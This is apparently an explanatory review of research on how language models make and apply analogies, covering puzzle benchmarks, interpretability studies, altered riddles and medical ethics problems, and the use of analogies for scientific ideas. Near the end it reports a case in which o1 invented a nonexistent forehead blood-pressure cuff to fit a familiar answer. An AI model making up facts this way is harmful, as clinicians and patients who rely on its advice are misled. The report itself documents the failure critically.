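Claude Opus 4.6 solved 88 per cent of the ordinary puzzles but passed all five further tasks on only 38 per cent. Kimi K2.5 solved fewer of the ordinary puzzles, 63 per cent, but passed all five tasks on about as many, 39 per cent. Across five models, the rate of passing all five tasks was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than the rate of solving the ordinary puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand, no model passed all five tasks on more than 8 per cent.

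Part of the drop comes from requiring success on every task. A solver with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of five independent tasks passes all five only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). To check how much the variety of tasks mattered, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had already passed all five tasks. It failed at least once in 25.5 per cent of trials when it tried all five tasks again, and in 20.2 per cent when it repeated a single task five times. Most of these failures therefore look like ordinary unreliability, and only a small part comes from having to use the rule in a new way.

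The models also began each task in a new session, so they had to work out the rule again every time. Sometimes a model wrote a correct program for a rule and then, in another session, misjudged examples that the program would have classified correctly. A person who had just worked out the rule would probably remember it. But nobody has given people all five tasks, and most of the models ran at low effort, so it is too early to call this a gap between models and people.

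### Which criticisms still stand

GPT-5.4 scored nearly perfectly on letter puzzles in a scrambled alphabet. Unless that score depended on having seen that particular alphabet before, the criticism that language models can solve these puzzles only in the familiar alphabet no longer applies to the best models. Large models also mostly don't share GPT-3's weakness with analogies between distant stories.

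None of these 2026 studies repeats the tests behind the other 2024 findings. They don't move the blank in a number matrix, replace the alphabet with symbols, or combine a scrambled alphabet with complications such as a reversed target. McGovern and colleagues shuffled their candidate stories, which stops the order from favouring the right answer overall, but they don't report whether a story's position changed its score. Models that reason at length may well pass all these tests. Until somebody runs the tests on current models, the old failures are poor evidence about those models, and success on letter puzzles doesn't show that the failures have gone.

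The evidence that models use unintended rules is more recent and harder to dismiss, since it comes from problems they solved. Choosing the second-smallest number is harmless if the only aim is to fill in that grid, but it matters when someone relies on the model to apply the intended rule to a new case, where the numbers may be different and nobody has an answer key.

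## What happens inside a language model that completes an analogy?

If a model is open, meaning that anyone can download it, researchers can study the rule it uses more directly than through its answers. They can record its intermediate calculations, change some of them and see whether the answer changes. Much of this work uses four-term analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", which need only one relation.

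### Words as points in space

Language models represent each word, or piece of a word, as an embedding, a list of numbers learned from text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two made-up numbers per word are enough to show the idea.

| Word | Embedding |
|---|---|
| man | (1, 1) |
| woman | (1, 2) |
| king | (6, 1) |
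| queen | (7, 3) |

The parallelogram model takes the step from "man" to "woman" and adds it to "king":

king − man + woman = (6, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, 2) = (6, 2)

The answer should be the word nearest to this point. If "queen" were exactly there, the four words would form the corners of a parallelogram. In this example, the nearest word is "king", at a distance of 1, while "queen" is about 1.4 away. "Queen" is the answer only if the rules exclude the words in the question.

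David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed the model in 1973, using a space with only a few dimensions. It became famous after 2013, when word2vec, a program that learns embeddings from large amounts of text, seemed to solve analogies this way. Tal Linzen objected in 2016 that the nearest word is often one from the question, as in the example above. In 2020 Joshua Peterson and colleagues found that a cruder rule, choosing a word similar to the third one, better predicted the full range of people's answers.

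*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) suggested that people may simply be poor at producing analogies. Liu and colleagues gave Peterson's 846 problems to six language models and asked people to rate a large sample of the answers. Five of the models scored higher than people on average, though by at most 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Raters tended to prefer a model's answers where they fitted the parallelogram better than people's did, but not where they were more similar to the third word. The models' advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, so the models scored higher mostly because they gave fewer poor answers.

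This is evidence that good answers fit the parallelogram, but not that models use it to find them. Liu and colleagues measured the fit in GloVe, a separate set of embeddings. The fit predicted people's ratings much less well when they measured it in the internal vectors (lists of numbers) of four open models.

One possible reason is that a model's vectors also hold spelling, grammar and other information. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) filtered the vectors of Llama-2-7B through the parts of the model that copy word meanings. On problems such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, accuracy rose from 47 to 80 per cent, even though the words in the question counted as possible answers.

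However, the method cannwork for opposites. If adding a vector *v* turns "possible" into "impossible", adding *v* again should turn "impossible" back into "possible". Then 2*v* = 0, so *v* is zero and the two words have the same embedding. Models can still name opposites, so they must use another method.

*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that in six open models, simple sums of vectors can approximate the answer, especially in later layers. Such results show that the arithmetic would work, but they don't show that the models use it to produce their answers.

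### Following one analogy through the layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates the vector for every word. In most current models, components called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones, and the vector at the last position determines the next word. Researchers can therefore block a connection between two positions, or use a method called patching to copy a vector from one place to another.

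In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) tested three language models on analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They kept only problems where the model knew both facts when asked directly, and removed any it could answer without the first pair. For each model, this left 500 analogies it completed correctly and 500 it got wrong.

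**Blocking connections.** Cutting the last position off from *Persuasion* made little difference, but cutting it off from "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" did much more harm, mainly in the middle and upper layers. By those layers, the vector for "Jane Austen" apparently held the information from the first pair that the model used to complete the analogy.

Lee and colleagues inserted these vectors into a different prompt that led the model to describe them in words. Facts about the individual people and books were present whether or not the model had solved the analogy. The relation, "author of", was much harder to find when the model had failed.

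To repair the failures, the researchers next replaced the first pair with one from an analogy that the model had solved, such as another book and its author. If the model still failed, they copied the vector for the second term onto the word "as".

| Repair | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures fixed by a new first pair | 38.4% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| Remaining failures fixed by patching | 38.1% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
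| Fixed in all | 61.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |

The patching results suggest that the model sometimes fails because it represents the relation but does not transfer it to the new case. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who mainly struggle to find the relation and can apply it fairly easily once they have it. That may be true of four-term analogies, but the students who had to adapt the garden solution to a marching band had trouble applying the method even when they had mapped it correctly.

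The percentages are also somewhat inflated. The repairs covered only three relations, and the patching figures come from whichever combination of layers worked best. All three models were small and are now old, so current models may not have the same bottleneck.

### A model trained on invented facts

Ordinary language models learn from so much text that nobody can say which examples taught them to use analogies. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, avoided this problem by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on invented facts. They made two groups of items with the same pattern of relations, so that every item in one group had a counterpart in the other. The network learned the relations and most of the counterparts, then had to name the counterparts left out of training.

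The network first memorised its training facts, then learned to combine them, the way a person concludes that Alice is Carol's grandmother because Alice is the mother of Carol's father. It could name the missing counterparts only later.

This last ability was fragile:

- It did not appear with only 100 kinds of relation, probably because too many items then had similar roles. With 1,000, the network sometimes learned it and later lost it.
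- It did not appear when training left out nine-tenths of the counterparts.
- Moderate weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's numbers small, made it appear sooner, but strong weight decay prevented it.
- Networks with vectors of 128 or 256 numbers learned it more readily than those with 64 or 512.

By contrast, the ability to combine facts survived strong weight decay and improved steadily with size.

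Minegishi and colleagues divide the network's solution into two parts. During training, the embeddings of the two groups moved into matching arrangements. To measure this, they added up the squared distances between counterparts, a total that fell before the network began to succeed. The network then applied a learned map, *f*, by adding it to the vector for the item in question:

counterpart ≈ item + *f*

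This is the parallelogram again, since the same step leads from every item to its counterpart. Two of Google's Gemma 2 models showed similar signs when given a small puzzle of this kind in the prompt. In the later layers, the vectors for counterparts moved closer together as the right answer became more probable.

Most of this evidence is correlational, as Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge. The task also makes the analogy easier to complete. A special symbol marks when to apply the map, the two groups match almost perfectly, and training supplies many of the correspondences. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system isn't given those correspondences. When the researchers made the two groups match less well, the network performed worse.

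### Relations as vectors

Interventions give stronger evidence than correlations, and the best-known one uses function vectors, which Eric Todd and colleagues described in 2023. Researchers show a model several pairs with the same relation, such as "hot, cold" and "big, small", and record the output of each attention head. They then shuffle the pairs so that they no longer share a relation, and restore the heads' original outputs one at a time. The function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads that do most to bring back the right answer. Adding the vector for opposites to a prompt containing only "fast" can make the model answer "slow".

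In *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors*, Kang, Wu and Lu (2026) improved these vectors with a little extra training. On six simple relations, an older model called GPT-J got 5 per cent right with no examples, 42 per cent with the original vectors and 75 per cent with the improved ones. Mixing vectors for 118 basic relations also improved four models' performance on analogies between distant domains, such as "blindness is to sight as poverty is to wealth". The models apparently contained information about relations that they were not fully using.

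A vector can produce the right answer without representing the relation abstractly. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors from open questions had almost nothing in common with those from multiple-choice questions, even when the relation was the same. They then looked for heads whose outputs stayed similar for the same relation across formats and languages, and called the sum of these outputs a concept vector. In all four models they tested, none of the five best heads for concept vectors was among the five best for function vectors.

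The table shows how each kind of vector for opposites affected Llama 3.1 70B. The prompt contained examples of opposites and of French translations, and ended with the word "salty". Without any of these vectors, the model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2 per cent.

| Vector taken from | Function vector's largest effect | Concept vector's largest effect |
|---|---|---|
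| Open questions in English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su", as in *sucré*, up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The concept vector had much the same effect wherever it came from, while the function vector also reproduced the format it came from. But concept vectors do little unless the prompt already contains examples of the relation. In earlier tests by the same group, when the prompt had no examples, the larger Llama model succeeded 58 per cent of the time with a function vector added and 2 per cent with a concept vector.

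Finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* that the concept vector could represent the right relation while the model gave a wrong answer. Sometimes the model may have lacked the word needed to complete the analogy. In other cases, its later layers may not have used the relation. The 2026 experiments do not settle whether concept vectors normally feed into the answer or belong to a separate backup system.

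The 2025 study also found no representation of "next" or "previous" shared across tasks. Llama 3.1 70B named the next or previous item in familiar lists, such as the days of the week, with 98 per cent accuracy, but it seemed to represent "next" differently in each kind of task. On letter-string puzzles, its accuracy was 35 per cent with the usual alphabet and zero with 10 or more letters moved. The method could have missed a more complicated representation. Newer models have nearly perfect scores on some scrambled-alphabet puzzles. They may represent "next" more generally, or they may solve the puzzles without a general representation by working through the alphabet step by step.

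### Heads that track roles

A relation such as "opposite" has a familiar name and many familiar examples. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) instead used patterns that don't depend on what the words mean. In an ABA pattern, such as "cup sky cup", the third word repeats the first, while in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. After two examples made of randomly chosen words, Llama 3 70B completed a third correctly 95 per cent of the time.

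Suppose the examples follow ABA and the last one begins "hat frog". The researchers identified three groups of attention heads:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the words in each example and mark the last one as an A.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use the examples to predict that another A comes next.
3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that is the A in the unfinished example, which is "hat".

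To test this, Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts in which the same word was an A in one and a B in the other. Copying the outputs of the early or middle heads from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the other pattern's answer. Switching off the most important heads in any one group soon reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, but when they started with the least important heads in the same layers, they had to switch off nearly all of them to get the same result. This is stronger evidence than decoding alone, because it shows that the model depends on these heads for the task.

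Still, the roles are not perfectly abstract, because the early and middle heads keep some trace of the particular words. The middle heads are largely the same ones that produce function vectors, which vary with the format of the question. These heads might therefore represent "A" differently in another format, but the experiment did not test this.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on the same patterns to find out when such roles develop. They swapped the internal signal for one pattern with the signal for the other and counted how often the answer changed to match. It almost never did after training on 200 examples, and always did after 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the answer changed to match 5 per cent of the time when the network had learned two patterns and 95 per cent when it had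 learned ten.

Varied training data therefore made the network more likely to represent roles. A simpler network without attention heads also changed its answer every time, so the transformer design was not essential. Of the heads that Yang and colleagues had found, the transformers developed only the early ones, and they completed the pattern in a different way. Researchers do not yet know how the simpler network represents the roles.

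A network could also score well without learning the rule. In one test, each word had appeared only as an A or only as a B during training. Networks with small vocabularies solved new problems that kept this arrangement but failed when Li and Webb reversed it, because the networks had learned which words usually appeared as A and which as B.

### Is this structure mapping?

Some parts of structure-mapping theory have a partial counterpart in these models.

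| Part of the theory | Closest counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Relations kept apart from objects | Concept vectors; heads that mark roles | Traces of the words or the format remain |
| One-to-one correspondences | Matching arrangements of embeddings | Training supplied many of the correspondences |
| Candidate inferences | Function vectors; the learned map; retrieval heads | Models can represent a relation and still fail to apply it |
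| Systematicity | None shown | The tasks do not test for it |

The role-marking heads are arguably more like LISA than SME, because LISA's main problem was also how to record which object fills which role.

Lee and colleagues also looked for correspondences between stories. They compared the vectors for the words in two stories and counted two words as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart. In one analogy, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When a model correctly chose the analogous story over one that only shared the source story's vocabulary, the source story usually had more matches with the analogous story. When the model chose wrongly, the source story had more matches with the other story in most layers. This resembles alignment, but the measure counts only mutual matches, so it can't show that the model itself limits each item to one partner. The researchers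 also didn't change the matches to see whether the model's choice changed.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns systematicity. "Author of" is a single relation, and the parts of an ABA pattern are not causally connected. To test for systematicity, researchers could give a model two equally familiar facts about a source, only one of which is causally connected to the rest of the match, and see which fact it carries over. If the model carried over the connected fact more often, they would then need to disrupt its representation of that connection and check whether the difference disappeared.

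Most of these experiments also study a single prediction, made immediately after the prompt. Newer models usually write out their reasoning before answering, so they can list correspondences, reject some and start again. Part of the mapping may take place in that written reasoning, which experiments on a single prediction would not measure.

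## Do AI systems choose the right analogy for a new problem?

The prompt for a letter-string puzzle or a four-term analogy contains the source, but most problems that people bring to an AI system come without one. Someone who describes a patient or a research problem usually doesn't say which earlier case it resembles, and may not know. The model then has to find a source itself, and it can choose a poor one even if it would correctly map any analogy it was given.

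Choosing an analogy is the retrieval step, where people often recall cases that only look like the target. Retrieval is hard to study in a language model because the output seldom shows which earlier material shaped it. Researchers have mostly worked around this by writing problems that resemble a famous one but have a different answer, so that a model reveals its source when it gives the famous problem's answer. They have also asked models to produce analogies and examined the results.

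### Famous riddles without the trick

In an old riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish, yet each person gets one. The answer is that there are only three people: a man, his father and his son. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the three fish to four, so four people can have one each and there is no trick. They altered 29 other riddles in the same way, changing a few words but keeping the style.

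Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered both versions of every riddle ten times. A hundred people answered six riddles each.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models: correct | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People: correct | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Models: looked for a trick | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| People: looked for a trick | 63.3% | 11.6% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance fell the least. About 91 per cent of their mistakes on these riddles came from answering as if there were a trick.

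The models might have been recalling the particular riddle, or they might have learned only that riddles usually have tricks. To find out which, the researchers gave each model the first 40 per cent of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. These effects were modest, but they resemble negative transfer in people.

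The wording may have misled the models too, since "How is this possible?" suggests that something needs explaining. But people saw the same wording and mostly weren't misled. A more serious limitation is that no model ran in its reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for only an answer and a one-sentence explanation. The results therefore apply to models that answer immediately.

### The same mistake in medicine

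A familiar source can also mislead a model about medical ethics. In 2025 the New York hospital system Mount Sinai described a study by Shelly Soffer and colleagues that altered well-known problems in the field. In one original, parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. The researchers changed it so that the parents had already agreed, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal.

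Another was the puzzle about a boy who is injured in an accident with his father. The surgeon can't operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. When the researchers stated that the surgeon was the boy's father, some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother. Mount Sinai gives no figures for individual models.

In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) tested models available at the end of 2024. They wrote 100 multiple-choice questions that suggest a familiar answer but contain a fact that rules it out. In one, a patient is taking a drug that prevents clotting, a detail that often precedes a question about bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain. Five doctors averaged 66 per cent, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1,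 scored 52 per cent. But on the 20 questions that most of the doctors got wrong, they averaged 36 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51 per cent.

### Does reasoning first prevent the mistake?

Reasoning at length gives a model time both to recognize that a problem differs from a famous one and to revert to the famous version. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles. One puzzle was based on Fibonacci's rabbits, which breed every month, but specified that the rabbits were permanently infertile. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the usual growing population.

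To separate this mistake from simple misreading, Jang and colleagues counted only attempts in which the model showed it understood the altered condition. On problems adapted from a mathematics competition, the reasoning model QwQ-32B got 49 per cent of these right, while the model it was built from, which doesn't reason at length, got 59 per cent. On a second set of problems, the figures were 48 and 56 per cent. The margins of error overlap, so these tests don't establish that reasoning lowered accuracy, but they show no sign that it helped.

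The researchers also compared each paragraph of a model's reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy held up until about 40 per cent of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution than to the altered one, then fell sharply. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the reasoning went on.

A more recent paper, *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), tested models on counter-intuitive probability problems, whose wording can suggest a familiar but wrong approach. Models generally did better with reasoning turned on, but even strong models did noticeably worse when given misleading suggestions.

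Reasoning seems to help less when the right answer conflicts with a general expectation. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested whether models could predict the effects of policies. Reasoning step by step usually multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 17, but only by about 5 on counter-intuitive cases. In one of these cases, more parents collected their children late after daycare centres began fining them for it. Models were right about this case only 39 per cent of the time, although it is among the best-known experiments in behavioural economics. How often researchers had cited a case made no significant difference. A model can therefore also fail by not using a relevant case it has almost certainly read about.

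So 2026 models that answer without reasoning first still make this mistake, and reasoning makes it less common but doesn't eliminate it. We won't know how much reasoning helps the strongest models until someone tests them with reasoning turned on, using problems like the altered riddles.

### Asking a model to recall its own examples

If models don't reliably use the right source, a prompt can instruct them to look for one. *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested analogical prompting, in which a model recalls a few relevant problems, writes out their solutions and then solves the new one. This improved the accuracy of models available at the time by about 4 percentage points on average.

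The study did not compare relevant examples with irrelevant ones, so it could not establish that the model was reasoning by analogy. *Relevant or Random* (2024), by Qin, Xia and colleagues, made that comparison and found that on some tasks, random examples generated by the model helped as much as relevant ones or more. On a set of school mathematics problems, examples about biology did about 4 per cent better than relevant ones. The correctness of the solutions in the examples mattered most.

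An unrelated biology question has no structure that maps onto an arithmetic problem about shopping, so analogy can't explain why it helped. The examples may instead have shown the model what a careful answer looks like, or made it write more before giving its answer. Analogy could still have contributed on tasks where relevant examples helped more than unrelated ones. But an improvement after a prompt to "recall similar problems" is not evidence that the model used the similarity.

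The technique may also matter less now. *TopoBench* (2026) gave a reasoning model 100 puzzles about joining islands with the right number of bridges. Adding a worked example of a smaller puzzle changed its score from 60 to 59. The test covered only one kind of puzzle, and the researchers supplied the example, but the example was highly relevant. Jang and colleagues add that reasoning models tend to do worse when a prompt contains several examples.

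### How widely do models search?

Models asked for several analogies tend to draw them from the same few domains. Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, gave ten models sentences from collections of stories and metaphors and asked for ten varied analogies for each sentence. On average, the ten analogies came from only about two groups of domains. The most varied model, Grok 4.5, averaged 3.5 groups. For a sentence beginning "Don't judge a person", one model repeatedly used books and quiet rivers.

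Different models also made similar choices. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.72 on a scale where 1 means that two sets of text are indistinguishable, so consulting a second model may not add much variety. The researchers tried to increase variety in five small open models by changing how the models pick words, but this usually made the analogies worse. For one model, the setting that produced the most variety lowered the average quality score, given by another language model, from 4.28 to 3.80 out of 5.

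*Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (Shen, Druckmann and Zou, 2026) found much the same narrowness when models had biomedical research problems to solve, rather than the mostly literary sentences above. Even when told to look in other fields, the models named a new field in only 7 or 8 of every 150 suggestions.

They got more variety by splitting the request in two. A model first listed the objects in the problem and the relations between them, and found another field with similar relations. It then searched that field for a method. Other language models scored the results on 50 problems:

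| Model | Distance between fields, plain request | Distance, analogy method | Novel solutions, plain request | Novel, told to use other fields | Novel, analogy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.29 | 6.99 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.08 | 6.83 | 8.8% | 27.2% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.37 | 7.53 | 8.6% | 37.9% | 68.8% |

The greater distance is to be expected, because the method asks for analogies from other fields. Scores for structural depth were similar whichever method the models used. The novelty is more meaningful, because human judges also found the analogy method's solutions more novel in 78 per cent of comparisons with those from simply telling a model to use other fields. They thought 67 per cent of its solutions were reasonable approaches.

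Another way to widen the search is to provide a distant source, which seems to help people more than models. Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, had 140 people and seven models from 2024 and 2025 invent features for everyday products. Some started from a random source, such as a cactus for a backpack, while others started from something users need. About a thousand people rated the ideas. A random source raised the average originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93 out of 5. It didn't help the models overall, although their ideas were more original than people's with or without one. The two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, benefited only from the more distant half of the sources, by 0.12 points.

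Liu and colleagues suggest that models reach fairly distant ideas without help. This is compatible with the narrow range of ideas in the other studies, because a model's first idea can be more original than most people's even if its next nine are very similar to it.

The models also made better use of the sources. Given a pickle as the source for a car, many people suggested green, bumpy paint, while a model suggested capsules of brine that seal scratches. One researcher rated all 1,400 ideas and found that people mostly carried over surface features, while models mostly carried over structure or function. A second rater would have made the finding more convincing, but it fits the other evidence that good models can map a source onto a problem once they have it.

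### Do the borrowed methods work?

New ideas are useful to a scientist only if some of them work. Shen, Druckmann and Zou chose one promising solution for each of four biomedical problems, had an AI coding agent implement each one, and compared the implementations with published methods on existing data.

| Problem | Source | Borrowed method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how different cells respond to a treatment | Consumers responding to economic policy | Mixture models, which allow for several types of responder | Added to an existing method, cut its error in predicting the spread of responses from 1.65 to 0.13 |
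| Finding which cells signal to each other | A radio receiver picking out a signal | Signal-to-noise ratio | Beat 14 other methods on one of two measures |
| Measuring how the brain's two halves interact | Traffic in a communication network | A method for finding causes in data that change over time | Agreed well with the existing method (correlation 0.73) and predicted behaviour about as well |
| Predicting the properties of short strands of DNA or RNA | Chess | Tables that value a piece by its position | Improved a simple model on 11 of 12 tests |

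The chess example is the clearest transfer between fields. A chess program can store a value for each kind of piece on each square. Because these values change during a game, the program blends two tables:

value = *w* × opening value + (1 − *w*) × endgame value

where *w* falls from 1 to 0 as the game proceeds. In a strand of DNA or RNA, the effect of a short pattern also depends on where it is. The borrowed method therefore blends one table for the ends of the strand with another for the middle, and *w* depends on how close the pattern is to an end. The inference needs only that position matters in both domains, so it doesn't matter that a strand of DNA has no opponent.

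The analogy may have mattered less in two of the other cases, because mixture models and signal-to-noise ratios are general statistical tools that a biologist could have thought of without considering consumers or radios. In the brain study, Shaul Druckmann had helped to develop the existing method, so he was well qualified to judge the comparison but was not independent.

These tests show that the method can produce useful solutions, but not that they are better than solutions from a plain request, because the researchers didn't implement any of those. The researchers also chose which solutions to test, so the four successes don't show how often the method's solutions work.

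### Removing the vocabulary that hides a match

Sometimes another field has already solved the problem under a different name. Engineers who track a spacecraft, doctors who adjust a drug dose and scientists who forecast the weather may all use the same mathematics to update an estimate as measurements come in. An ordinary search misses the connection because the papers share few words.

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, recounts how Don Swanson found an unnoticed link between separate medical literatures in 1986. Some papers linked fish oil to the thickness of blood, and others linked the thickness of blood to Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation. Swanson's approach works only when both sets of papers mention the same concept.

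In *Same Problem, Different Field*, Kulikowski (2026) used a language model to rewrite papers without the vocabulary of their fields or the names of their methods. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, became "the stationary distribution of a damped random walk on a weighted graph". A simple program then compared the words in these descriptions, much as the first stage of MAC/FAC compares lists of relations.

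The test used 109 papers from 18 families of methods. Ranking pairs of papers by their original abstracts gave an average precision of 0.222, compared with about 0.04 for a random ranking. Using the rewritten descriptions instead raised it to 0.513, and adding a few standard labels, such as the type of data, raised it to 0.557. Four systems designed to compare scientific papers scored below 0.222 on the abstracts, because they group papers by topic.

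Kulikowski also checked whether the descriptions followed the mathematics. For ten papers, a model wrote one version that moved the same calculation to another field and one that kept the field but changed the calculation. The descriptions stayed closer to the original when only the field changed (similarity 0.72) than when only the calculation changed (0.46). The abstracts did not show this pattern.

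Critics have long complained that programs such as SME depend on people to write "flow" for both water and heat. A language model can now write such common descriptions, at least for papers that state their methods clearly, which partly answers the complaint.

Finding new matches was harder. Kulikowski searched 501 papers and excluded the pairs already in the test. Three language models judged the 30 highest-ranked pairs that remained. They accepted 8 as genuine, compared with none of 30 random pairs, so a researcher would need to read about four pairs to find one worth following up.

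Kulikowski also carried out four transfers of a method between fields. In one, the problem was to work out how a drug behaves in different patients. A specialised dosing program looks for the distribution *F* that makes the following sum as large as possible:

Σ log ∫ p(yᵢ | θ) dF(θ)

Here yᵢ stands for the measurements from patient *i*, and θ describes how a body handles the drug. Astronomers and computer scientists solve the same problem when they separate a mixture of overlapping groups. A freely available program for that problem reproduced the dosing program's output. This confirms that the two fields were doing the same calculation, and it could mean a hospital no longer has to depend on specialised software. It doesn't amount to a new medical discovery or show that patients would get better doses.

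### When nobody can check the answer

In all these transfers, researchers could test the result against data, so a poor analogy would have done little harm. Generating an idea with the analogy method costs about two cents per problem, and a coding agent can do most of the work of testing it. Mathematics allows an even firmer check, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on where the idea came from. The main danger with cheap tests is trying so many ideas on the same data that one succeeds by chance, so a successful idea needs a further test on new data. Experiments on cells or patients cost far more, so choosing a good source for the analogy matters more there.

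Advice about a transfusion has no such test. A model that confuses the case with the famous one can write as fluently as one that has read it properly, and it may invent facts to make the familiar answer fit. In one of Kim and colleagues' questions, about an amputated limb, o1 gave the usual advice to measure the patient's blood pressure again. It wrote that this could be done on the forehead with a special cuff, but no such cuff exists.

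Asking a model the same question again may not reveal the mistake. Kim and colleagues asked each model every question 15 times and found that even the best models were more consistent than their accuracy justified, often repeating the same wrong answer. A second model may also miss the mistake. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* reports that wrong arguments written by models may be especially persuasive to other models, probably because they read so much like correct ones.

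A better check is to change the fact that should decide the answer. A doctor could describe the transfusion case twice, once with parents who refuse and once with parents who agree. If the model recommends overriding the parents even when they agree, it is answering the famous case instead of the one described. If its advice changes as it should, the doctor still has to judge whether the advice is right.
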